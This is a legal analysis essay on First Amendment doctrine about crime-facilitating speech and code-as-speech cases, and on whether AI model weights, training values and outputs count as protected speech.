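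In 1999 Congress passed a narrower law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and distributing information on the subject "by any means". Teachers and distributors commit an offence if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence (paragraph A) or know that the recipient intends to use it that way (paragraph B). The maximum sentence is 20 years. Under the Senate's earlier wording, knowing that some unidentified reader would use the information might have been enough.

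The Fourth Circuit upheld paragraph (B) by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (December 2025). Arthur sold manuals and videos on resisting a tyrannical government. An FBI informant told him that federal agents had come to the informant's house and would probably return. Arthur then spent three hours explaining how to defend the house, partly with explosives. The trial judge sentenced him to 25 years, including 20 for the teaching. On appeal, Judge Agee held that the law mostly covers speech integral to crime.

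The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) excerpts the rest of the opinion. Agee compared teaching a would-be killer to build a bomb with handing him one. Someone who aids and abets a crime must share the criminal's intent, while paragraph (B) requires only knowledge of it. Agee called this "a distinction without a difference" for First Amendment purposes. But he read paragraph (B) as applying only when the teacher directs the information to particular people and already knows what they intend. He suggested, without deciding, that paragraph (A) better fits publishing to the world.

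Judge Gregory dissented, arguing that speakers always know their own purpose but can only guess at a listener's. Juries can also infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids learning the truth. Gregory worried about a professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a threatening letter from someone planning to attend. His concern is strongest for lectures and publications, and weak in a case like Arthur's, where the teacher is talking to one person and can stop.

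### Volokh's objection

Most information that helps criminals also has law-abiding readers. A report of a flaw in a bank's software, for example, is useful to the bank's customers as well as to thieves. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines this problem in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2004), with examples including gaps in security systems and websites that sell term papers. People read such information to protect themselves, judge public policy, expose official misconduct or satisfy their curiosity.

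Volokh would therefore protect speech that helps criminals, with three exceptions, which a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2005) quotes from a draft of the article:

- The speaker addresses one person or a small group, knowing that these listeners are likely to use the information for crime.
- The speech belongs to one of the few classes with almost no noncriminal value. Notes of a discussion at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center give passwords and Social Security numbers as examples.
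- The speech could lead to a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear attack or a plague. This exception applies even to speech that also has valuable lawful uses.

Lower courts often consider a speaker's purpose in these cases, as Volokh (2019) later noted, but purpose is irrelevant under his rule. Whether *Hit Man* was protected would depend on whether it had almost no noncriminal value, which is debatable because the book had other readers. The rule has the advantage of treating people who publish the same thing alike, without asking a jury to guess at their motives. Its drawback is that a seller who openly courts criminals could keep First Amendment protection if enough other people found the product useful.

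### Why knowing that someone will misuse a file is not intent

A publisher with a large audience can be almost certain that somebody will misuse its work. Suppose one in every 100,000 people who download a file will use it to commit a serious crime. With 1,000 downloads, there is about a 1% chance of any such crime. With a million, the publisher should expect about ten, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000, even though the file and the typical reader are the same. If knowing that somebody will misuse a work removed its First Amendment protection, a popular chemistry textbook would have less protection than an obscure one.

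Knowledge about a particular person is different because a seller can turn away a customer who announces a murder plan and still serve everyone else. A publisher who knows only that some unidentified reader will commit a crime would have to withhold the work from everyone to prevent it. At the Berkman Klein Center, Volokh made a similar distinction about an archive that copies web pages automatically. He said that its operators may expect it to pick up something illegal, but that this expectation is not knowledge.

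Paladin tried to use this difference to escape its concession, saying it had "intended" criminals to use *Hit Man* only in the sense that it knew some buyers would be criminals. Luttig refused to let Paladin reinterpret what it had signed, and added that a jury could in any case infer an actual purpose from the other evidence. No one proved that Mendelsohn and Bentsen had a purpose of promoting crime, but they had much more than a general awareness of misuse. They knew that most of their customers were breaking the law, and the buyer in this case had presented himself as a bookmaker.

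### A general-purpose open-weight model

A developer might publish the weights of a model for translation, programming and research, knowing that some people will use it for scams. The developer has not chosen a crime to assist, most uses are lawful, and it does not know which downloaders are criminals. These facts distinguish it from Barnett, Paladin and the sellers of SOAP. It also commits neither offence under section 842(p), even if the model can answer questions about explosives, because it has no criminal purpose and knows of no particular recipient who has one.

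These cases therefore give the government no good basis for treating the release as unprotected. That could change if internal messages showed that the developer wanted criminals to use the model, or if its staff helped a customer who had described a planned fraud. The government could still defend a general rule on releases under *Corley*, or argue that the First Amendment does not cover weights at all.

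### A model trained and advertised for fraud

Suppose someone further trains a downloadable model on scam messages, advertises it to criminals as a way to empty people's bank accounts, and helps buyers set it up. This is very close to *Mendelsohn*. The advertising and the choice of training data would also be evidence of intent under *Rice*. Offering the file to everyone would not help the seller, since Barnett and Paladin also sold to strangers. To prove aiding and abetting, prosecutors would still have to show that a customer had committed or attempted fraud with the model.

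The sales records could be decisive. A model that writes scam messages can have legitimate buyers, because many companies send their staff imitation scams as training. A seller who mainly supplied those companies would have a much better defence than one who advertised to criminals. The developer of the original model would not share the seller's intent merely by publishing the weights. The liability of a website that hosts the altered version is a separate question.

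### A model that tests show can help with a weapon

Suppose instead that a developer's own tests show that its model substantially helps someone make a biological weapon, and the developer publishes the weights anyway. The model's assistance may be as specific as the instructions in *Hit Man*. But the tests don't show what any downloader intends, and the model still has many lawful uses.

A prosecutor could argue that the weights are "information pertaining to" the manufacture of a weapon under section 842(p). Even if a court agreed, paragraph (A) would require proof that the developer intended a violent crime, and paragraph (B) would require proof that it gave the weights to a particular person it knew intended one. The developer would be at much greater legal risk if it gave the weights to someone who had told it of such a plan, or to a terrorist group. Giving them to a terrorist group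 would raise the separate law against material support for such groups, which the Supreme Court considered in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

The test results could matter more in a lawsuit by victims. Luttig suggested that civil liability for aiding a crime may require only that the crime be a natural consequence of the help, and the tests would be strong evidence of that. He assumed that the First Amendment demands more when instructions have lawful uses, but he did not have to decide the point. The victims could argue that a developer with such results knows far more than a publisher who only foresees misuse. The developer would reply that it had no purpose to assist an attack, and it would have the better argument under Luttig's reasoning.

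Volokh's third exception might apply if the weapon could cause a plague, because it depends on the scale of the harm and not on the speaker's intent. But it is a scholar's proposal, and lawmakers would still have to pass a law that used it. A law forbidding release after certain test results would apply even to developers who meant no harm. The government could not defend such a law simply by citing *Barnett* or *Rice*, where the evidence pointed to an intent to help criminals. It would have to rely on *Corley*, persuade a court that the First Amendment does not cover weights, or ask for a new exception for catastrophic harm.

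## How much of this case law binds any court

None of the decisions behind these four views concerned model weights, so none settles how a judge must rule on a law about weights. They can still control how a judge reasons about code, but only in the region whose appeals court issued them.

| Decision | What the court held | How the case ended | Where it binds today |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mendelsohn*, Ninth Circuit, 1990 | A program sold to illegal bookmakers was unprotected | Convictions affirmed | Nine western states and two Pacific territories |
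| *Rice v. Paladin*, Fourth Circuit, 1997 | The First Amendment is no complete defence for a publisher that intends to help murderers | Sent back for trial; settled in 1999 | Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia, North and South Carolina |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | The licence for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint | Opinion withdrawn in 1999; trial court ruled for the government in 2003 | Nowhere |
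| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment covers source code | Sent back to the trial court with the licence question undecided | Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky, Tennessee |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | Code is speech, but a law may restrict what it does if it passes intermediate scrutiny | Order against Corley upheld | New York, Connecticut, Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, Fifth Circuit, 2016 | No preliminary injunction for the publisher; the court did not decide whether its files were protected | Settled in 2018 | Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi, on temporary relief only |
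| *Green*, D.C. Circuit, 2022 and 2024 | The ban on circumvention tools is content-neutral and not invalid as a whole | Challenge failed | District of Columbia |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Third Circuit, 2026 | A publisher must show that the restricted use of its code is expressive | Dismissal affirmed; Supreme Court petition pending | New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, U.S. Virgin Islands |

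California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is in the Ninth Circuit. Because that court withdrew *Bernstein*, its closest binding decisions are *Mendelsohn* and the drug-recipe case, *Barnett*. The seller lost in each, but neither decision would settle a case about an ordinary developer, because both depended on the sellers' dealings with criminals. A federal judge in San Francisco could therefore adopt the reasoning of *Junger*, *Corley* or the Third Circuit. State judges have even more freedom, because they must follow the Supreme Court on federal law but generally need not follow federal appeals courts.

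Precedent is firmer on what judges must do once the First Amendment applies. All courts must follow the Supreme Court's decisions in *Reed* and *City of Austin* on content-based laws, *O'Brien* on mixed speech and conduct, and *Freedman* and *Lakewood* on licensing. Fletcher relied largely on *Freedman* and *Lakewood* when she criticised the encryption licence in *Bernstein*. If a judge found that weights are speech, a licensing rule with no standards or deadlines would be vulnerable under those two decisions, whatever the status of Fletcher's opinion.

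### How *Bernstein* ended

Fletcher's opinion stood from 6 May to 30 September 1999 and never took effect. The courts had suspended the trial judge's order against the licensing rules while the government appealed. A 1999 notice, preserved by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, warned that anyone posting encryption software online still had to comply with those rules. In September most of the Ninth Circuit's eligible active judges voted to rehear the case, and Hug withdrew the opinion in an order that gave no reasons.

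Eleven judges were due to rehear the Bernstein case, but the Commerce Department changed its rules first. From 14 January 2000, people could post freely available encryption source code without a licence if they emailed the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. That October, the department applied the same rule to the matching object code. The government's lawyers argued in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (McCallum, Shapiro and colleagues, 2002) that the change had removed the requirement central to Bernstein's claims.

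On 26 January the Ninth Circuit cancelled the rehearing and returned the case to Fletcher's panel, as Bernstein's lawyer Cohn (2000) reported in *Bernstein case remanded to panel*. The panel asked whether the trial court should take over, and both sides said yes. They disagreed about the trial judge's 1997 order against the old rules. The government wanted the panel to cancel the order, while Bernstein, in EFF's *Letter Brief* (2000), offered only to leave it suspended. The panel never reissued its opinion. It sent the case back to Judge Patel on 11 April, according to the list of filings on Bernstein's page *Bernstein v. United States*.

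Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002. He argued that the relaxed rules still obstructed research because, for instance, cryptographers writing code together at a conference might have to find a telephone line and email a notice. McCallum and colleagues replied that the rules did not apply to such discussions. One of them, Anthony Coppolino, assured Patel at a hearing that October that officials did not want an email from researchers "every time they change something in an algorithm". Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" (quoted in Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

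Accounts of the ending differ partly because they describe different steps. Krause writes that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the rehearing as moot, but that happened in 2000, and the lawsuit continued until 2003 and did not end in a settlement. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case summary with the court's docket, records a judgment for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing (he had no actual or threatened injury to sue over). According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the court dismissed the case on ripeness grounds (the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide). The government had argued both points, and Patel's words fit either. News reports date the dismissal to 15 October, the day Bernstein announced it.

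### *Junger* after the rules changed

The January 2000 change also came while Junger's appeal was pending, but the Sixth Circuit ruled anyway and left the trial court to decide whether he could still challenge the licensing scheme. Krause's account of the case stops there, and neither she nor Blackman and Flores, the lawyers for Defense Distributed, cite any later ruling. By then Junger could post source code without a licence, so he had much less to gain from continuing.

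The Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge because it found that the First Amendment covers source code. That finding is part of the holding even though there was no final ruling on the licence, and the court has not withdrawn it. Martin's description of intermediate scrutiny has less authority because he never applied it to the licence. A judge in Ohio would still have to decide whether model weights are similar enough to source code for the holding to apply.

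When Patel dismissed Bernstein's case, *Junger* became the leading decision on publishing encryption code. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, a 2003 blog post, admits that its author had doubted Junger should sue at all, because a law professor who wanted programs for a course seemed a weaker plaintiff than a mathematician who wanted to publish his own research.

### How "code is speech" became a slogan

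Programmers had good reason to regard these unfinished cases as victories, because they wanted to post encryption code and after January 2000 they could. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, reported that people credited the lawsuits with forcing the government to cut back its controls drastically. *Junger* also included a short, quotable sentence holding that the First Amendment protects source code, and both McCullagh and the blog post repeated it when reporting the end of *Bernstein*.

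For 25 years no appeals court rejected that sentence. In *Green*, Tatel wrote that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed that communicating through code is speech, but he did not have to decide the point because the government had conceded it. Krause notes that lawyers often cite *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* as the origin of a theory that the First Amendment presumptively protects all code. None of the three decisions went that far, since Fletcher and Martin ruled only on source code and Newman only on code that conveys information to a person.

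Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing its rules to derail his case. McCallum and colleagues disputed this for the 1996 move from the State Department to the Commerce Department, pointing out that the President had announced it three weeks before Patel ruled. The dates support them, but the 2000 change is more suspicious because it came after the government lost on appeal and before the rehearing. Whatever the motive, no appeals court decision on whether the encryption licence was constitutional still stands. The government could end a challenge to a rule on weights in a similar way, by exempting the kind of release the challenger wants or promising not to prosecute. The challenger could then publish, but other developers would have no precedent to rely on.

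Lawyers may still ask a judge to follow Fletcher's reasoning, provided they disclose that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion. McCallum and colleagues objected in 2002 that Bernstein was citing it "as if it were circuit precedent". To decide how much weight such an opinion deserves, judges consider how well it is reasoned, what evidence it rests on, how close its facts are and whether other courts agree. Fletcher's opinion is strong on reasoning and evidence. The vote to rehear the case counts somewhat against it, but judges can vote to rehear a case because it is important, without thinking the result wrong. *Junger* is still good law, but its reasoning is less thorough, so a judge outside the Sixth Circuit might reasonably find *Bernstein* more helpful. Krause's opinion can also be persuasive, as the Florida order adopting her five factors shows.

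### Where the appeals courts disagree

Blackman and Flores describe the split as a dispute about when a court should consider function. In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers source code, and function matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. Courts in the Third Circuit consider function first, so the publisher must show that the restricted use expresses something before the government has to justify its law. Krause gave a second reason for dismissing the complaint, which was that it didn't identify the restricted files, but when a decision rests on two reasons, courts generally treat both as binding.

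Krause expressly rejected Martin's approach, so the two courts do conflict, but more narrowly than the petition suggests. Both accept that the First Amendment can cover code. They would disagree about source code whose publisher has not shown any expressive use, which the First Amendment covers in Ohio but not in New Jersey.

Blackman and Flores say that *Junger* would cover the gun files, and that the split therefore determines the outcome of their case. That is doubtful, because Martin's holding was about source code, and Krause observed that design files for 3D printers may not fit that category. The Sixth Circuit would first have to extend its rule to those files, as it would for weights.

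The petition also lists the Second and D.C. Circuits as agreeing with *Junger*, but the Second Circuit agrees only in part. Judge Newman treated the posting of DeCSS as speech and then considered its function. However, he also accepted that commands to a machine are not speech, and Judge Krause used that distinction. The D.C. Circuit did not have to choose a side because of the government's concession in *Green*. The Ninth Circuit has no current decision on the question. The clear conflict is therefore between two courts, and the Second Circuit is closer to *Junger*.

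### The petition in the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation filed their petition, No. 26-184, with the U.S. Supreme Court on 10 August 2026. On 23 September the clerk circulated it for the justices' private conference on 9 October, and the next day the Court asked New Jersey for a response. As of early December, the state's opposition of 25 November was the last entry on the docket, and the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

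If the Court refuses to hear the case, every decision in the table stays as binding as it is now. A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so it would not make Krause's test binding outside the Third Circuit or weaken *Junger* in the Sixth. The split would remain until the justices took another case, possibly one about model weights.

Four justices must vote to hear the case, and even then the law would not change until the Court ruled. If the publishers won on the First Amendment question, every court would have to treat code that communicates as covered by the amendment and consider its function at a later step. The lower courts would then take up the questions Krause left open, including whether New Jersey can justify its law. A developer of an AI model would still have to persuade a court that weights communicate something. If the justices adopted Krause's test instead, *Junger* would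 no longer be binding, and publishers everywhere would have to show expressive use. The Court could also avoid the disagreement by holding that the complaint was too vague under any test.

The petition's other question is venue, or which court should hear the case. In April 2021 a federal judge in Texas transferred the claims against New Jersey's attorney general to that state. The plaintiffs appealed the next day but did not ask to pause the transfer, and the New Jersey court took over the claims. A year later the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was an abuse of discretion and told the Texas judge to ask for the case back. The New Jersey court refused three times. Krause upheld its decision to keep the case, reasoning that the request was not binding and that courts defer to each other out of courtesy.

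The justices could take up venue alone. If New Jersey won, Krause's First Amendment ruling would stand. If the publishers won, the Court would probably vacate the Third Circuit's judgment, and Krause's opinion would be only persuasive authority, like Fletcher's. If the Court reversed on venue without vacating the rest, lawyers could dispute whether the First Amendment ruling still bound anyone. The case would go back to Texas, where the trial judge would have no binding decision on whether the First Amendment covers code, because the Fifth Circuit left that question open in 2016.

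## Do model weights express anything?

In the first court challenge to a rule on model weights, the parties will have to argue about whether weights express anything. If weights are speech, the government must show that its rule passes at least intermediate scrutiny. Otherwise, the challenger needs another basis for a First Amendment claim, such as the rights of people who use the model.

Lawyers took up this debate in early 2024, when a Commerce Department agency asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using open models. In another comment, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might apply the amendment to export controls on weights. Rozenshtein set out to answer that comment.

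### Weights as an edited collection of speech

Paradis makes the most developed case that weights are speech. He limits the argument to language models, which developers train on text. He assumes that models trained on other material, such as moves in the board game Go or the shapes of proteins, have only whatever protection scientific data has.

Paradis begins with the distinction in computer science between the instructions a machine carries out and the data it works on. The algorithms in an AI system produce a result, and many have a "temperature" setting that makes the answers more or less random. The weights are data, and they usually stay the same while the algorithms work on them. Paradis accepts that the government can regulate most algorithms under the lenient *O'Brien* test, because they express only how to do something. But he argues that a language model's weights are a special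 kind of data, because they represent a large body of human speech.

People also choose the speech that a model is trained on. Researchers have written many papers and dissertations, including part of Paradis's own, on how to select training text so that a model represents the world in a desired way. Copyright law protects a collection of other people's writings if the compiler used judgement in selecting and arranging them. Paradis finds the same principle in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". Companies do not lose First Amendment protection for this activity by using algorithms to apply their policies to huge numbers of posts.

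A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis points out that Chinese officials take this effect seriously. They audit the training data and answers of Chinese models, and developers there remove politically sensitive material before training.

Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by arguing that nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. Software has to decode almost all digital speech before a person can understand it. Speech also doesn't need a clear message, since the First Amendment covers music. He concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, although he thinks some could survive it.

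### The case that nobody speaks through weights

Rozenshtein places code on a spectrum. The less its form and function resemble people communicating in words or notation, the weaker the case for treating it as speech. Weights are near the weak end, because they are a list of billions of numbers that people mainly use to run a model. He considers the argument that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, and accepts that they are in a sense a compressed version of the training text. But people do not usually download them to study that text.

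He developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article defending a California bill on the most powerful models. They argue that weights fail the test from *Spence*, the case about the flag with a peace symbol. No person writes the weights, so nobody intends them to convey a particular message, and nobody is likely to understand one because no person can read them.

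They also deny that a model's answers reveal the developer's message. Developers build these systems to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither they nor the user believe or know. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. The three lawyers conclude that a model is a tool for expression, and that such tools get some First Amendment protection but less than speech itself.

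Later writers reach a similar result by separating weights from the algorithms around them. Mark and Scher compare an AI system to a skyscraper, whose plans include both expressive architecture and purely structural parts such as lift shafts. They think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms that train and run a model, which engineers write in Python, discuss and study at university, but probably not the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise describe weights as mainly functional and their distribution as conduct. They treat a model's outputs separately because listeners may have rights in them.

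Paradis makes the same distinction between algorithms and weights but gives weights the stronger protection. He focuses on what the file contains, while Mark and Scher focus on who reads it. Judge Krause's test in the 2026 gun-file case looks at how people use code, which favors Mark and Scher's approach. Paradis can at least argue under *Moody* that a developer's choices matter even if nobody studies the file.

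### Data that controls a machine

Paradis is right about the technical distinction. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) also observes that models are not code and are not made up of code. But weights still determine what the machine does. If two models share a design, the same software can run both, and a user who replaces one set of weights with the other may turn a translator into a program that finds security flaws without changing any of the software's instructions.

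The gun-file plaintiffs made a similar argument when they called their files mere stores of information, and it did not persuade Krause. She compared the files to navigation charts, which are full of data, and this suggests that she would not treat weights as speech simply because they are data. Calling weights instructions would not exclude them from protection either, since the First Amendment covers recipes. A court would need to know what people communicate by sharing weights, and it could not determine that just by classifying them as data or instructions.

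### Who chooses what the weights contain

No person sets a model's individual weights, but this proves less than Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein suggest. No photographer sets each pixel of a digital photograph, yet photographs can be speech because people choose what to photograph and how. Developers make choices too, but their choices determine less of the result. A photographer can see whether a picture shows what they wanted, while a developer can check only a tiny sample of what a model might write.

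*Moody* therefore supports Paradis only in part. Social media companies show people the posts they have selected. Someone who downloads weights cannot browse the training text, and the model mostly produces new text that no editor selected. The Court described the *presentation* of a compilation as expressive, and it is not obvious that a developer presents its training data to anyone. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority opinion, wrote separately that it might matter if a company let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful, because a person might then not have made the expressive choice.

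Atkinson and colleagues note that models can sometimes reproduce text and images from their training data exactly or almost exactly without consulting an outside database, and suggest that this may make a model a kind of database itself. If a file contains a complete poem in coded form, it is hard to see why the coding should deprive the poem of First Amendment coverage. Memorised text is therefore good evidence that weights contain speech, although the weights of a large model take up far less space than its training text and cannot hold most of it word for word. The developer does not usually choose which passages the model will memorise, so their presence is poor evidence that the weights contain the developer's editorial judgement.

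Paradis's argument is strongest for a model whose makers chose its contents carefully for a recognisable purpose, such as one trained on a single author's letters to reproduce that author's style. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model trained on much of the public internet. Atkinson and colleagues reject First Amendment protection for almost all outputs of general-purpose models, but they also accept that the case for protection is stronger when a developer directs a model towards particular outputs.

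Even if weights are speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny. Paradis compares a limit on a model's size to a law on the resolution of images or the tone of music. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York rule that made performers at a stage in Central Park use the city's sound equipment and technician to control the noise. The Court agreed that music is speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the rule had nothing to do with what the musicians were saying. Courts could also apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that restricts weights because a model can break into computer networks, as *Corley* suggests.

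### Values that developers train into a model

In a newer argument, Özden (2026), then in his last year of law school, identifies a message that developers do intend. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* concerns a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department. According to Özden, Anthropic refused to provide models that would assist with mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Özden argues that the government could not force Anthropic to build such models.

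Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites celebrating marriages she opposed. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document of about 30,000 words that describes the values it wants them to have. The company has said that Claude uses this text to generate example conversations and rank possible answers, which then become training data. Its researchers also decide, for instance, whether the model refuses too many requests and when to stop training. He concludes that the weights contain an interpretation of the constitution's words, much as a website's code contains the designer's message.

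This answers the claim that nobody writes weights better than Paradis's point about selecting text does, because a person has written down a message and the training is meant to put it into the model. There is some evidence that the training works. Özden cites independent researchers who tried over dozens of conversational turns to make one Claude model violate its constitution and succeeded about 2% of the time.

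The argument has difficulties as a defence of open-weight release. In *303 Creative*, the parties had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what makes a product expressive. The case also concerned compulsion, and a law against releasing a model does not make its developer adopt values it rejects. The developer can still publish the constitution, which communicates the values it chose for the model far more clearly than the weights do. People who download the weights can also train the model further until it no longer follows those values.

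The theory could also extend to products that few people would call speech. Özden imagines a company that trains robot bodyguards to use deadly force, and admits that strict scrutiny of a law against training robots to kill seems harsh. He proposes that the legislature instead forbid robots to kill, so the company could comply by changing the training, the software or the hardware. Lawmakers could likewise write a rule on weights that names a dangerous ability and lets the developer decide how to remove it.

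Özden worries mainly that, without protection for training, Congress could require every model to support the president's policies. Courts could probably block such a law under *Sorrell* because it would favour a viewpoint, and they would not need to decide that weights are speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

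### What researchers can read from weights

The claim that no person can read weights is less true than it was in 2024, when Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein pointed out that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin to understand one medium-sized model. Interpretability, the field that studies models' inner workings, has since made progress.

In late 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons, the processing nodes in a model, are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), summarises Goodfire's evidence. In models that divide their work among specialised groups of neurons, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity increased prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons responded to one kind of context for one identifiable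 reason. Software could also describe a neuron's role in English well enough to predict when it would respond. The blogger found the work convincing overall but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to models with secret designs.

A full explanation of how models work is still a long way off. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted towards safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team still writes of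 models, on the home page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

These methods also differ from reading source code. Researchers usually run the model on an input and examine the numbers it computes along the way, called activations. They are studying how the weights behave in use, and the list of weights alone would tell them very little.

Progress in interpretability only partly helps a developer argue that weights are expressive. It shows that weights contain information people can understand, which *Corley* requires of code. But an expert can learn from an object that nobody has used to communicate, as a geologist does from a rock. If the First Amendment covered everything from which an expert can extract information, it would cover Kerr's padlock. In *Corley*, programmers wrote and read code to explain ideas to one another. To match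 that evidence, a developer would need to show that researchers exchange weights for a similar purpose.

Model weights sometimes express something. A researcher who claims that certain neurons perform subtraction can publish the model so that others can test the claim by switching those neurons off. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher considered it important that cryptographers publish code so that their colleagues can test it. Weights published with a scientific claim serve much the same purpose, even though the claim itself is in the accompanying article. However, most people who download a popular model want to use it for practical tasks.

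### Three releases under the Third Circuit's factors

Krause's five factors for deciding whether the First Amendment covers code do not give the same answer for all weights. Three hypothetical releases illustrate this. A company posts a frontier model, one of the most capable available, for general use. A scientist posts a model that can add numbers using a few thousand weights, with notes explaining which weights handle each step. An activist posts a copy of a frontier model in public defiance of a law against releasing it.

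| Factor | Frontier model for general use | Annotated research model | Frontier model posted as protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Billions of numbers nobody can read unaided | A few thousand numbers with a written guide | Billions of numbers nobody can read unaided |
| Use in context | People run it or train it further | Researchers trace its calculations and test the notes | Some people only notice the protest; others run the model |
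| Who communicates with whom | Mainly users with a machine | A scientist with other scientists | An activist with officials and the public |
| Purpose | To write, translate, program and do other tasks | To support a claim about how models work | To oppose the law |
| What the release communicates | Disputed; perhaps the developer's choice of text or values | A method of addition and evidence for it | Opposition, through the act of posting |

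The scientist has the best claim. The release resembles Bernstein's publication of Snuffle, because experts can study it and use it to test an idea. The government could reply that the scientist may publish the notes without the weights, but then nobody could check whether the notes were accurate. Winning might matter little in practice, since few laws on dangerous models would apply to a model that adds numbers.

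A company could not get the same result by attaching notes to a frontier model. Krause asks about the particular use that the law burdens, so a judge would ask whether people download the file to read the notes or to run the model. If a frontier release does have a genuine research audience, the company should identify it in the complaint and give examples of studies that need the weights, because the gun-file plaintiffs lost by leaving out this kind of detail.

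Without such evidence, the company posting for general use has the weakest claim of the three. Its best argument would combine Paradis's point about selecting text with Özden's point about values. If Krause meant to exclude only code with no expressive purpose, a detailed account of those choices might be enough. If she requires the restricted use itself to be expressive, the company would probably have to rely on what users write with the model. Weights have a better claim than gun files here, because a language model produces sentences while a 3D printer produces an object. But the expression may then belong to the users and not to the company.

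The activist's message is clear, but it comes from posting a forbidden model rather than from the weights, since posting a different forbidden model would make the same point. Krause repeats the Supreme Court's warning in *O'Brien* that an "apparently limitless variety of conduct" does not become speech just because someone intends it to express an idea. An announced protest against a law on weights should still qualify as speech, because the public would understand the message. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply here, but expects the government to win if its law passes the same test as the draft-card law in *O'Brien*.

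The result could change if the protest did not involve a working model. The blogger Alec Muffett responded to Rozenshtein's article by predicting that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, each of which takes four characters to print in hexadecimal, so the whole model would need 28 million shirts at 10,000 characters a shirt. A single shirt would be recognisable as a protest, but nobody could run the fragment of the model printed on it. The government would have no safety reason to ban the shirt, so a ban would look like an attempt to suppress the message.

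### The right to use a model

A ban on weights could violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model, even when the developer cannot show that the weights are speech. Rozenshtein gives the example of video games. He does not think that a game's object code is itself protected, but the government could not ban its sale, because people need the code to play the game.

Users could claim a right to receive what the model writes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had any. Mark and Scher consider listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting a model's outputs, but they add that these rights apply only if the outputs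 are speech. Atkinson and colleagues argue that the outputs are not speech because models have no intention to communicate, and that users therefore generally have little or no right to receive them.

Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounts that the first judge to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that it is at an early stage of the lawsuit, and the parties then settled. Lyons believes that many outputs are protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises the judge's reasoning as contrary to both law and logic.

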